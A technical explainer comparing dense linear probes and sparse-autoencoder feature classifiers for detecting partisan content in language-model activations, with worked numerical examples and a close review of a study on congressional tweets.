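# Sparse autoencoder features and dense probes as detectors of partisan content

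## How the two kinds of classifier read political text

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers. In probing, researchers train a much smaller program on these vectors to sort texts into categories. They have two main designs for political text. A dense probe uses the vectors directly. A sparse-feature classifier first passes them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses them as a few active entries from a very large dictionary, and then uses those entries to classify the text. Researchers add this step in the hope that many entries will match themes a person would recognise, such as voting rights or inflation.

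Suppose a research team wants to flag partisan posts on a social network. It already runs an open-weight model over every post, so collecting the model's internal activations takes little extra compute, and it has several thousand labeled posts. The team still has to decide which activations to use, which of the two classifiers to fit to them, and what its label means. The last decision probably matters most, though it gets the least attention.

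### Activations, layers and tokens

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector called an activation. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studies tweets from members of Congress using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A tweet of forty tokens produces 1,280 activations, or a little over five million numbers, but a linear classifier needs a single vector of fixed length.

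Researchers mostly choose which layer to use by experiment. Tam fitted a separate classifier at each layer and compared them. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to each attention head, a component within a layer that moves information between tokens. They used 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat.

Choosing which tokens to read is harder. In models of this type, a token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. That is why Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use only the last token in their main tests, as Tam does. Pooling instead combines the values from all tokens into one vector. Max-pooling, for example, keeps the highest value each entry reaches anywhere in the text.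 It can catch a loaded phrase in the middle of a long post even if the phrase has little effect on the last token's activation. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary notes on detecting prompts about biological weapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues estimate that max-pooling gave their classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. It did better on their machine-written test sets, while the last token did better on the human-written one. They suspected overfitting but could not confidently explain the difference. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also treats pooling as a choice to be tested.

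Some models produce enormous activation values at a few token positions, often the first, and these values have little to do with what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in activations lies along one dominant direction. Excluding the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Pooling over tokens in Llama should therefore leave out the first one, but this is not enough for Qwen.

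A team can also score each token separately instead of pooling. Kim and colleagues did this with essays that the models wrote on immigration and abortion, colouring each token by how liberal or conservative its activation scored. The colours show where in a text the slant appears, which a single score for the whole text cannot do. However, they judged the colourings by eye and left a systematic evaluation for later work.

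### The dense probe

A dense probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, on the raw activation h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The vector w holds one weight for each dimension of the activation h. The product w·h multiplies each activation value by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then converts w·h + b, where b is a constant, into a probability p that the text belongs to the positive class. If the classes are the two American parties, it makes no difference which one counts as positive.

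Training adjusts w and b until p is high for positive texts and low for the rest. With 4,096 weights and a limited number of texts, unconstrained training would fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers therefore usually add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small without forcing any to zero. The probe stays dense, with every dimension contributing to p, and no single weight has a meaning that a person could identify.

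The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) uses this distance, the dot product of the activation with the probe's direction, on its own as a partisan score. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097, so the two groups separate well but overlap. A probe that predicts a position on a scale instead of a class doesn't need the sigmoid. Kim and colleagues predicted such a position with ridge regression, which fits w·h directly to the number under the same L2 penalty.

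### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and produces a much longer vector z. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and most entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

ĥ = b_d + Σ z_i d_i

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and b_d is a constant vector. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder fails to rebuild. Tam's SAEs expand 4,096 dimensions into 32,768 features, eight per dimension. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to extract interpretable features from a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

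Nothing in the design so far makes z sparse. The older remedy puts a price on activity. The encoder computes z = ReLU(W(h − b_d) + b_e), where W is a matrix of learned weights, b_e is another constant vector, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training then minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature strengths times a constant λ. This is still a standard way to write the method, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives essentially the same loss. Gao and colleagues explain that because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, it shrinks all strengths towards zero, including those that ought to be large. The penalty also needs careful tuning. Tam's first SAEs used it and reconstructed the activations well, but they were not sparse, with more than 27,000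 of the 32,768 features active on the average input.

Tam switched to TopK, the method that Gao and colleagues recommend, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The encoder keeps the K largest values of z and sets the others to zero. Tam set K to 64, so about one feature in 500 is active on any given input.

An SAE learns its dictionary of features without labels such as "Republican", and the features it learns have no names. *Position* (2025), which gives examples of concepts that SAEs learned from congressional speeches, treats naming as a separate problem. Some researchers name a feature themselves after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, as Tam did with the top thirty tweets for each feature she inspected. Others have a language model read such texts and write a short description, called an automatic feature label. Both kinds of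 name are hypotheses about the feature and can be wrong.

### The sparse-feature classifier

With z in hand, the second kind of classifier looks just like the first:

p = sigmoid(v·z + c)

The classifier now has one weight v_i for each feature and a constant c. Tam fits it to all 32,768 features. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues train such classifiers with an L1 penalty, this time on the weights, as do Kantamneni and colleagues. They use it because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer features to inspect.

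A k-sparse classifier goes further and admits only k features chosen beforehand. (The small k here counts the features that the classifier may use, on any text. The K of TopK counts the features that may be active on one input.) Kantamneni and colleagues choose them with a simple rule. They average each feature's strength over the positive training texts, average it again over the negative ones, and take the absolute difference:

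|mean of z_i over positive texts − mean of z_i over negative texts|

The k features with the largest differences go into the classifier, and ordinary logistic regression sets their weights. The classifier uses k = 16 when the goal is for a person to be able to read it and k = 128 when the goal is performance. Gao and colleagues set k to 1, fitting a separate classifier to each feature and keeping the one that best predicts the label.

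The rule takes little compute, but it scores each feature separately and favours those that fire often. If a feature is active on one Republican tweet in 200 and on no Democratic tweets, its activation is excellent evidence that a tweet is Republican. But its average activation differs little between the parties, so a small k will probably leave it out.

### One sentence, two scores

In this invented example, both classifiers read the sentence "The IRS is coming after working families while grocery prices soar." To keep the arithmetic short, activations have three dimensions, the SAE has four features, and b_d is zero. The positive class is Republican. The model's activation for the last token is h = (2.5, 3.8, 1.0).

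| Feature (invented label) | Strength z | Decoder direction d | Weight v | Share of sparse score, z × v | Share of dense score, z × (w·d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the tax authorities | 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.56 |
| Rising prices | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Working families | 1 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.10 |
| Voting rights | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

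The sparse-feature classifier's shares add up to 2.8, and adding its constant of −0.8 gives 2.0. The sigmoid of 2.0 is 0.88, so the classifier estimates an 88% chance that a Republican wrote the sentence.

The dense probe is applied directly to the activation h, without using the features. With w = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and b = −0.7, it computes 0.5 + 1.9 + 0.1 − 0.7 = 1.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.86. Its score can still be split into feature contributions, because h equals the reconstruction plus the error. These contributions, shown in the last column of the table, sum to 2.42, compared with the probe's 2.5 before the bias is added. The missing 0.08 comes from the reconstruction error, which the dense probe can use but the sparse-feature classifier cannot. The active features rebuild the activation as (2.6, 3.6, 1.0), which is close to h but not the same.

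The row for "working families" shows the other difference. The sparse-feature classifier treats the phrase as evidence that the speaker is a Democrat, while the dense probe treats it as slight evidence against. The probe has only three weights for four directions, so it cannot set each direction's effect independently. Tam makes the same distinction in her own data between a feature's alignment with the probe's direction (w·d in the table) and its coefficient in a classifier trained on features. The two can differ, so an explanation of one classifier may not explain the other.

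A k-sparse classifier with k = 2 might keep only the tax and voting-rights features. Its classification of this sentence would then depend only on the 3 in the first row.

### Comparing scores with AUC

Most studies in this literature compare classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly drawn positive text a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

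If a classifier gives three Republican posts scores of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.40, and three Democratic posts scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, there are nine ways to pair a Republican post with a Democratic one. The Republican post scores higher in every pair except 0.40 and 0.55, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Labeling every post above 0.5 Republican gets two of the six wrong, an accuracy of 67%. Dividing all the scores by ten and keeping the 0.5 cutoff would lower the accuracy to 50% but wouldn't change the AUC. AUC depends only on how the posts are ranked, so it is a fair way to compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

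AUC is a less complete guide for someone who has to flag posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts are partisan, a classifier with an AUC above 0.9 may well catch 80 of them but also flag a tenth of the others. That makes 990 false alarms, so only about one flag in thirteen would be right.

### Five things "partisan content" can mean

Both classifiers learn whatever separates texts with one label from texts with the other. Studies in this area attach at least five different labels to political text, and these labels are easy to confuse because several of them tend to be correlated in American politics.

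The easiest label to obtain is the author's party. Tam's data are 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress, each labeled with the party of the member who posted it, so the label describes the tweet only indirectly. In Tam's example, Rand Paul, the Republican senator from Kentucky, posts "Happy Festivus" every December, and the greeting counts as a Republican text. A classifier could learn to treat "Festivus" as a sign of a Republican author. This would be a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The team would discover the mistake only under distribution shift, when it applied the classifier to a different kind of text, such as posts by ordinary users who like the joke.

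Vote-based measures of ideology place lawmakers on a scale instead of sorting them into two parties. The usual measure, DW-NOMINATE, starts from a table showing whether each lawmaker voted yea, voted nay or abstained on each bill. A statistical model then finds the positions that best account for these votes, placing lawmakers who vote alike close together. The first dimension runs from −1, most liberal, to 1, most conservative. Voteview's *Data* (2021), the documentation of the database that publishes the scores, states that NOMINATE assumes a member's position is fixed throughout their career; a variant, Nokken-Poole, estimates positions separately for each Congress. Votes also reflect more than belief. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* cites evidence that parties influence their members' positions, and notes that formal research often prefers the more neutral term "ideal point".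 As a label for text, the score has the same weakness as party, since every tweet by a senator gets the same number. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (2023) uses random samples of 100 tweets per senator, which better suits a score that describes a person. Tam rejects vote scores for her purpose because they carry no information about how partisans talk.

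Slant of wording is a property of the text itself, and human readers have to label it. Ad Fontes Media, which rates American news outlets from left to right, has at least three analysts score each article, including one each from the left, centre and right. It then combines the article scores into a rating for the outlet. A researcher who gives that rating to every article the outlet prints is labelling the source, not the text, and will count a right-leaning paper's weather report as right-leaning.

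Intent to persuade is distinct from partisanship, since a writer can argue forcefully without favouring a party. Nobody can observe intent, so the label comes either from readers, who judge whether the writer is trying to change a belief or prompt an action, or from the text's source, such as a collection of campaign advertisements.

The last target is a claim whose truth is disputed. Its label usually comes from a fact-checker's verdict or, more crudely, from the reputation of the outlet that printed it. A simple classifier may be enough to predict such a crude label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, relies on linear classifiers that count words and short phrases. It argues that if such simple models score close to the maximum, a high score is not evidence of sophisticated inference.

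Three short texts show how far the targets can come apart. The second and third are invented.

| Text and author | Party | Votes | Slant | Persuasion | Disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy Festivus", Rand Paul | Republican | His career score | None | No | No |
| "Get your flu shot before Friday", a county health office | None | None | None | Yes | No |
| "The 2017 tax cuts paid for themselves", an economist without a party | None | None | Right | Perhaps | Yes |

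A classifier for one column may be useless for another because of how it is trained. Members of both parties try to persuade. If they do so equally often and equally hard, a feature for persuasive language has the same average strength in Republican and Democratic tweets. The difference of means is then zero, so the selection rule for a k-sparse classifier discards the feature. Putting weight on that feature's direction would not help a dense probe predict party either. A classifier trained on party will therefore not use information about persuasion, even if the activations contain it.

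Probes can transfer between targets when the labels are strongly related. Kim and colleagues used probes trained only on DW-NOMINATE scores to predict Ad Fontes ratings for 400 news outlets. The predicted and actual orderings agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 across three models, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the prompts contained no articles from these outlets. Each prompt named an outlet and stopped where a statement would begin, just as the training prompts had named a lawmaker. The probes picked up what the models associate with "Fox News" or a senator's name, and a team that wants to flag unsigned posts has no such name to use.

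## Why sparse features might help or hurt

A team with unsigned posts needs a classifier that responds to partisan wording, not to quirks of its training sample. In research notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the patterns a classifier can learn into three kinds. Noise holds only in the training texts and fails on new texts from the same source. A spurious correlation, like the "Festivus" one, holds throughout that source but not outside it. True signal holds both within and outside the source. They argue that enough data eliminates the problem of noise, so with a large sample the question is whether a classifier relies on true signal or spurious correlations.

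Sparse features may help because they make a classifier less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Without a regularization penalty, the 4,096 weights of a dense probe on Llama could fit almost any labeling of 4,000 tweets, even a random one. A k-sparse classifier with k = 16 fits only 17 numbers, its weights and a constant. That is enough if the concept is a simple combination of a few dictionary entries, but too few to combine hundreds of faint regularities that happen to match the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this restriction, a form of inductive bias, to help most when data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, and to add little on a large, balanced sample. By that reasoning, sparse features are more likely to show an advantage on a few hundred hand-labeled posts than on Tam's 190,491 tweets.

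But counting only 17 numbers understates the freedom to fit the data, because the selection rule also picks the 16 features from tens of thousands. Suppose 1,000 features each fire on a random 5% of tweets, regardless of party, and the team has 20 tweets from each party. Each feature has a 2.7% chance of firing on at least three Republican tweets and no Democratic ones, so about 27 of the 1,000 will look like Republican markers by chance.

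### What the dictionary keeps and loses

The relation between the two classifiers follows from the SAE's own equation. Writing e for the reconstruction error turns that equation into

h = b_d + Σ z_i d_i + e

Taking the dot product of both sides with the dense probe's weights w gives

w·h = w·b_d + Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·e

Tam uses this identity to split a partisan score into parts. The identity also implies that a classifier that may use every feature can copy any dense probe except for the term w·e. If each feature has the weight v_i = w·d_i and the constant is c = b + w·b_d, the classifier's score equals the dense probe's score minus w·e, which was 0.08 out of 2.5 in the invented sentence about the IRS. A k-sparse classifier usually cannot copy the probe this way, because most of the weights w·d_i are not zero.

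The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to the size of w·e, because SAE training reduces the total squared error regardless of which directions matter for party. If a partisan direction accounted for 1% of the variation in the activations, an SAE could lose it completely and the reconstruction error would rise by only one percentage point. A much larger error at right angles to w would not affect the classifier. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a published SAE for Gemma-2-9B with a normalised squared error of 0.21, which is easily large enough for a useful direction to have been lost.

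In a toy experiment, *Feature Hedging* (2025) trains an SAE with a single feature on artificial activations that contain two independent concepts, one present 25% of the time and the other 20%. The feature learns the first concept, leaving the second without a feature of its own. The constant b_d absorbs the second concept at its average strength, 0.2, so the error e contains 0.8 of it when it is present and −0.2 when it is absent. All the variation in the second concept therefore ends up in e, where a dense probe can use it but a sparse-feature classifier cannot.

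The identity explains the probe's score, but not the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues ranked an SAE's features by their alignment with a probe for true and false statements, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, while removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%. A detector can be accurate without relying on the features that drive the model's answers. But Smith and colleagues had hoped that sparse classifiers would generalise because SAE features approximate the concepts the model uses, and a large w·d_i is weak evidence that the model uses feature i.

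### What a nonlinear encoder can add

An SAE computes z from h alone, so z cannot contain information that h lacks. But the SAE can put the information in h into a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use.

Suppose a model represents two issues along one line, with border security at +1, taxes at −1, and texts on other subjects at 0. This causes little interference if few texts mention both issues. In an invented sample, Republicans write about the two issues equally often and Democrats write about neither. A dense probe has one weight to set on this line. Whether that weight is positive or negative, half the Republican texts score above the Democratic ones and half below, so the probe's AUC is 0.5. A ReLU encoder can turn the line into two features, max(0, h) and max(0, −h), where h is a text's position on the line, and a classifier that adds them separates the parties perfectly.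 The dense probe cannot do this because the weight it gives each feature is w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the feature's decoder direction. The two decoder directions are opposite, so one feature's weight is always minus the other's.

In superposition, a model's activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that under superposition, a linear classifier may be unable to recover a concept even if the model represents it linearly. They compare bounds on the number of dimensions needed when k of n concepts are active at once. The number grows as k log(n/k) for nonlinear recovery and as (k²/log k) log(n/k) for linear recovery. With a million concepts and 100 active, that gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and Llama's 4,096 falls in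 between. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for recovering every concept. Detecting one label is easier, so a dense probe for party may work even if linear recovery of every concept would fail.

The theoretical advantage looks real but small in practice, and SAEs did not capture it in tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. They first built artificial data in which they knew the true concept directions, then tested classifiers on combinations of concepts left out of the training data. A slow solver that works out the active concepts separately for each input reached about 97% accuracy when given the true directions. SAEs did much worse, mainly because many of their decoder directions were wrong, and running the solver on those same directions did not fix the problem. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, over eight tasks such as sorting news by topic, TopK SAE features averaged 94.6% accuracy,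 raw activations 95.6%, and the solver, using a dictionary it had learned itself, 95.8%.

### How many features make a party

A k-sparse classifier depends on the label being a simple combination of features, and party may not be one. Take a feature that fires on 10% of Republican texts and never on Democratic ones, a near-perfect marker when it appears. Draw one text from each party. In 10% of pairs the feature fires on the Republican text, which wins. In the other 90% it fires on neither, and AUC counts a tie as half a win. The AUC is

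0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.5 + 0.10/2 = 0.55

That is barely better than guessing. A binary feature that fires on a share p of one party's texts and a share q of the other's has an AUC of 0.5 + (p − q)/2.

Five features that each fire on 10% of Republican texts and no Democratic ones cover half the Republican texts if no two fire on the same text. That gives an AUC of 0.75, and it takes eight to reach 0.90. Real issues overlap, since a tweet about gas prices may also attack the president. If the features fire independently, five cover only 41% of Republican texts, the AUC is about 0.70, and it takes 16 to pass 0.90. If each feature fires on only 1% of Republican texts, which is still often for a dictionary of 32,768 entries with 64 active at a time, it takes at least 80 to reach 0.90.

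A dense probe can combine evidence from any number of issues. Its weight vector w can point roughly along the sum of the Republican issue directions minus the sum of the Democratic ones, and so pick up a little from each. This is one reason why a difference in performance between a dense probe and a classifier that uses a small number k of SAE features may be due more to the size of k than to SAEs.

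Tam asks whether the probe's direction reflects one "political feature" inside the model or the sum of many narrower ones. The simplest candidate direction, the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one, has an AUC of 0.715 at layer 18, against 0.945 for the trained probe at the same layer. Tam concludes that the partisan representation has more than one dimension. The gap is consistent with that, but it would also appear if there were a single partisan direction overlaid with unrelated variation, because a trained probe can learn to subtract the unrelated part and a difference of averages cannot. Her inspection of individual features is better evidence, because two of the highest-weighted ones respond to bundles of issues rather than to party as such. One fires on attacks over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and the other fires on voting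 rights.

### Why a sparse classifier can miss the signal

Smith and colleagues found that their dense probe detected harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts better than their sparse classifiers did. They had expected sparse features to help because they assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple logical expression built from concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own feature or small cluster of features. They give four possible explanations for the result and guess that the answer is a mixture of them.

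The label may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a classifier with a small k. The arithmetic above suggests that party could be such a label. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent may be fuzzy because it depends on the labelers' values, but they find this hard to reconcile with how well the dense probe generalised. The same worry applies to labels for slant, because readers with different politics have to agree on a score.

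The label may instead be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components badly, so that the feature for a concept fires on only some of the text it should. The SAE may also have missed some components altogether, in which case the classifier must approximate the missing direction with the features it has. A better SAE might fix either problem.

The remaining explanation concerns the inductive-bias argument itself, because a dictionary can contain features for spurious patterns as easily as for meaningful ones. "Festivus" or a senator's standard sign-off can have its own feature. The selection rule takes whichever features best separate the training texts, and sparsity does not favour the meaningful ones. A person or a language model would have to read the features' labels and remove the spurious ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where sparse classifiers had generalised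 poorly, asking a language model to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight. Smith and colleagues had already used SAE features to find and remove spurious patterns from their training data, which helped the dense probe too.

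### Splitting, absorption and poor sensitivity

SAEs have three known faults that can make them learn a concept badly. The first is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A gun-control feature that fires on 10% of Democratic texts might split into ten features, for topics such as background checks and school shootings, that each fire on 1%. The AUC of a single feature would then drop from 0.55 to 0.505. A classifier that uses all features can combine the ten if it has enough data to learn ten weights instead of one, but a classifier limited to k features will probably leave most of them out when k is small.

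Absorption is harder to spot. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" feature that fails to fire on a text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. The pressure for sparsity causes this, since fewer features need to fire when one feature's direction includes both meanings. In political text, a gun-control feature might fire on every relevant post except those about an assault-weapons ban. If those posts make up three of the ten percentage points, its AUC falls to 0.535, and anyone who reads its label will think it covers all ten. The dense probe is unaffected because the narrower feature's direction includes the gun-control component, which still contributes to w·h.

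Absorption is a special case of poor sensitivity. A feature has poor sensitivity when it often fails to fire on texts similar to those that activate it. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity by showing a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, having it write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new texts activated the feature. They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed their filters. Among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

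That is only 6% of the interpretable features, so the typical feature is not this unreliable. However, the filters dropped rare features and those that did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples, so the remaining features may be simpler than average. The misses do not seem to come from poorly generated texts. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE. A team that uses a larger dictionary to get more specific political features should therefore expect those features, on average, to miss more of the texts they are meant to detect.

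### Ideology as a scale

Kantamneni and colleagues used only yes-or-no tasks, reasoning that researchers mostly think of SAE features as on or off. Party affiliation fits a yes-or-no task well enough, but ideology is a position on a scale, and a dictionary of separate features may be an awkward way to represent it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, which are smooth lines or surfaces on which neighbouring points have similar meanings, as with temperatures, ages or days of the week. An SAE could in principle represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of features whose strengths change along it. In the five types of SAE they trained, however, each feature usually responded to a limited stretch of the manifold, the stretches overlapped, and rebuilding the manifold took many more features than it had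 dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

If an SAE splits ideology this way, the arithmetic of composite concepts applies again. Suppose a left-right scale has ten equal intervals, each with its own on-off feature, and texts are spread evenly along it. Each feature on the right half then fires on a fifth of right-leaning texts and no left-leaning ones, which gives it an AUC of 0.60. Separating the two sides perfectly takes all five right-half features. A dense probe needs only one direction if the scale is roughly straight. Kim and colleagues predicted DW-NOMINATE scores successfully with linear probes, which suggests that much of the scale is.

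The evidence on ideology itself is thin. Bhalla and colleagues include political bias among their continuous concepts, and they found a distinct cluster for it when they grouped features by which ones fire together or exclude each other. But their texts on political bias came partly from GPT-5, and their main measure of how many features a manifold uses is an average over all the concepts. Feature strengths are also graded, so one feature for "conservative" and one for "liberal" could cover the scale between them if an SAE learned both.

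Sparse features that each cover a separate stretch of the left-right scale could help a team that wants to flag partisan posts from either side. Those posts lie at both ends of the scale, with neutral ones in the middle. A classifier on sparse features can give positive weight to the features for both ends, while a dense probe that measures position along the scale ranks one side's posts highest and the other's lowest. To flag both, the probe would have to use a different direction in the activations that tracks how partisan a text is regardless of its side.

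## The direct comparison on tweets from members of Congress

*The Amplifying Mirror*, by Tam, appears to be the only published study that tested a dense probe and a sparse-feature classifier on the same partisan texts. The dense probe performed slightly better. Tam's main aim was to change what a model writes, so the comparison is brief and leaves out several checks that a study of detection would need.

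Her 190,491 tweets come from PoliticalTweets, a public collection of posts by members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023. Each entry gives the text, date, account and party. Some of the posts are hardly political. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, posted "Ice cream?" with a link, and one post by the Democratic senator Bob Casey contains only a link. The party labels are also sometimes imprecise. For example, Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, is labeled a Democrat.

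Tam first asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which party each tweet's author belonged to, and its answers were correct 64.4% of the time. She then looked for information about the author's party in the model's activations.

### The dense probe, layer by layer

Tam scored the probe at each layer by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the tweets into five parts and testing the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

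The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4 and between 0.67 and 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and rose gradually to 0.945 at the last layer. From layer 14 onwards, the five training runs produced nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 0.90 or above, where 1 would mean identical directions. Tam chose layer 18 to study more closely because the direction is stable by then and enough layers remain for a change made there to affect the output. A team that only wants to detect partisan posts could instead use the layer with the highest AUC.

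Tam gives two AUCs for the layer 18 probe. The cross-validated AUC is 0.935. The abstract quotes 0.945, which she obtained by projecting the tweets onto the trained probe's direction. That projection presumably includes tweets the probe was trained on, which would explain the higher AUC, and Tam calls 0.935 the more conservative estimate. Only 0.935 is fairly comparable to the cross-validated AUC for SAE features. Using 0.945 would inflate the difference between the classifiers from 2.4 points to 3.4.

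Neither AUC can be compared directly with the model's 64.4%, which is an accuracy, but the probe's accuracy can be roughly estimated. The two parties' average scores on the probe's direction are 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. So the activations probably contain considerably more information about party than the model's answers do, as Tam concludes.

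### The gap at layer 18

At layer 18, Tam's sparse-feature classifier had a cross-validated AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the dense probe. This means that if each classifier ranked random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the dense probe would put 6.5% of the pairs in the wrong order and the sparse-feature classifier 8.9%, over a third more. By the last layer the two are almost equal, with AUCs of 0.945 for the dense probe and 0.944 for the sparse-feature classifier, or 5.5% and 5.6% of pairs in the wrong order.

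Tam's chart labels the sparse version a "64-feature" SAE, but the classifier uses all 32,768 features. Her result therefore doesn't test the k-sparse classifiers that a person could read in full, and nobody knows how well 16 features would do on these tweets. They would probably do much worse if party is a composite of many narrow issues. The usual rule for choosing the k features might also hurt performance, because it compares party averages one feature at a time and ignores how features vary together. Tam's simplest dense direction, the difference between the parties' average activations, has the same limitation and reached only 0.715 at layer 18 as a result.

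Tam attributes the shrinking gap to partisanship being spread across more directions in earlier layers than 64 active features can represent, then concentrated in fewer directions in later layers. That may be right, but she did not run the obvious test of varying the number of active features. If 64 is too few at layer 18, raising the number to 128 or 256 should close the gap there. The gap may also shrink simply because the last layer's SAE reconstructs its activations better, but Tam does not report the reconstruction error for each layer.

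A third possibility is that the sparse-feature classifier has more to learn from the same data. It has eight times as many weights as the dense probe. If all features were equally busy, each would fire on

190,491 × 64 / 32,768 ≈ 372 tweets

and in practice some will fire on far fewer, which leaves little evidence for setting their weights. Part of the gap could then come from badly estimated weights, with no information lost. But the classifier at the last layer has just as many weights and nearly ties with the dense probe, so this is unlikely to be the main cause.

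Tam also reasons that if there were no gap, the dictionary would capture the partisan signal in full. This does not quite follow, because an SAE's encoder can make some information easier for a linear classifier to use while losing other information, and the two effects could cancel. Two classifiers with the same AUC may also rank different pairs of tweets incorrectly.

### A dictionary made from the test data

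Tam trained her SAEs on the same congressional tweets that she used to compare the classifiers. This gave the SAE features an advantage they would not have in ordinary use, but they still did worse than the dense probe at layer 18. An SAE trained on these tweets can devote its features to what members of Congress write about, while a published SAE trained on general text must also cover topics such as cooking and computer code. The training data also included the tweets in each test fold, though not their party labels.

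The choice also has a drawback. If the SAE trained only on last-token activations, it had fewer than six training examples per feature, and a larger collection of political text might have produced better features. So Tam's result is not an upper limit on how well SAEs could do on political text, nor is it a good estimate of how an off-the-shelf SAE would perform.

Tam first trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these left over 80% of the dictionary active on the average input. A classifier fitted to their activations would have been a poor test of sparse features, and she reports no AUC for one.

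Tam also trained TopK SAEs on activations compressed by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. At every layer, these did about two AUC points worse than the ordinary version, possibly because the compression discards directions that vary little overall but carry some information about party. Another variant combined the middle layers in one SAE. It was competitive with the single-layer SAEs at intermediate depths, but Tam rejected it because she needed to intervene at one particular layer, which a team that only wants a detector wouldn't need to do.

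Tam trained 70 TopK SAEs. The SAEs and probes together took more than 50 hours of GPU time in the final run and more than 1,000 over the development period. She does not say how much of this the SAEs used, but the dense probe doesn't need them. A team that only wants a score for each post would do extra work to train an SAE and get a slightly worse ranking.

### The ten heaviest features

The SAE's advantage is that it provides a list of features to inspect. Tam looked at the ten features with the largest weights in the layer-18 classifier and read the thirty tweets that activated each one most strongly. She found that five were recognisably ideological and almost exclusive to one party. The other five were harder to interpret, and she describes one of them, feature 7612.

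| Feature | Party of its top 30 tweets | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | Republican opposition rhetoric |
| 27872 | 29 Republican | Crime and inflation |
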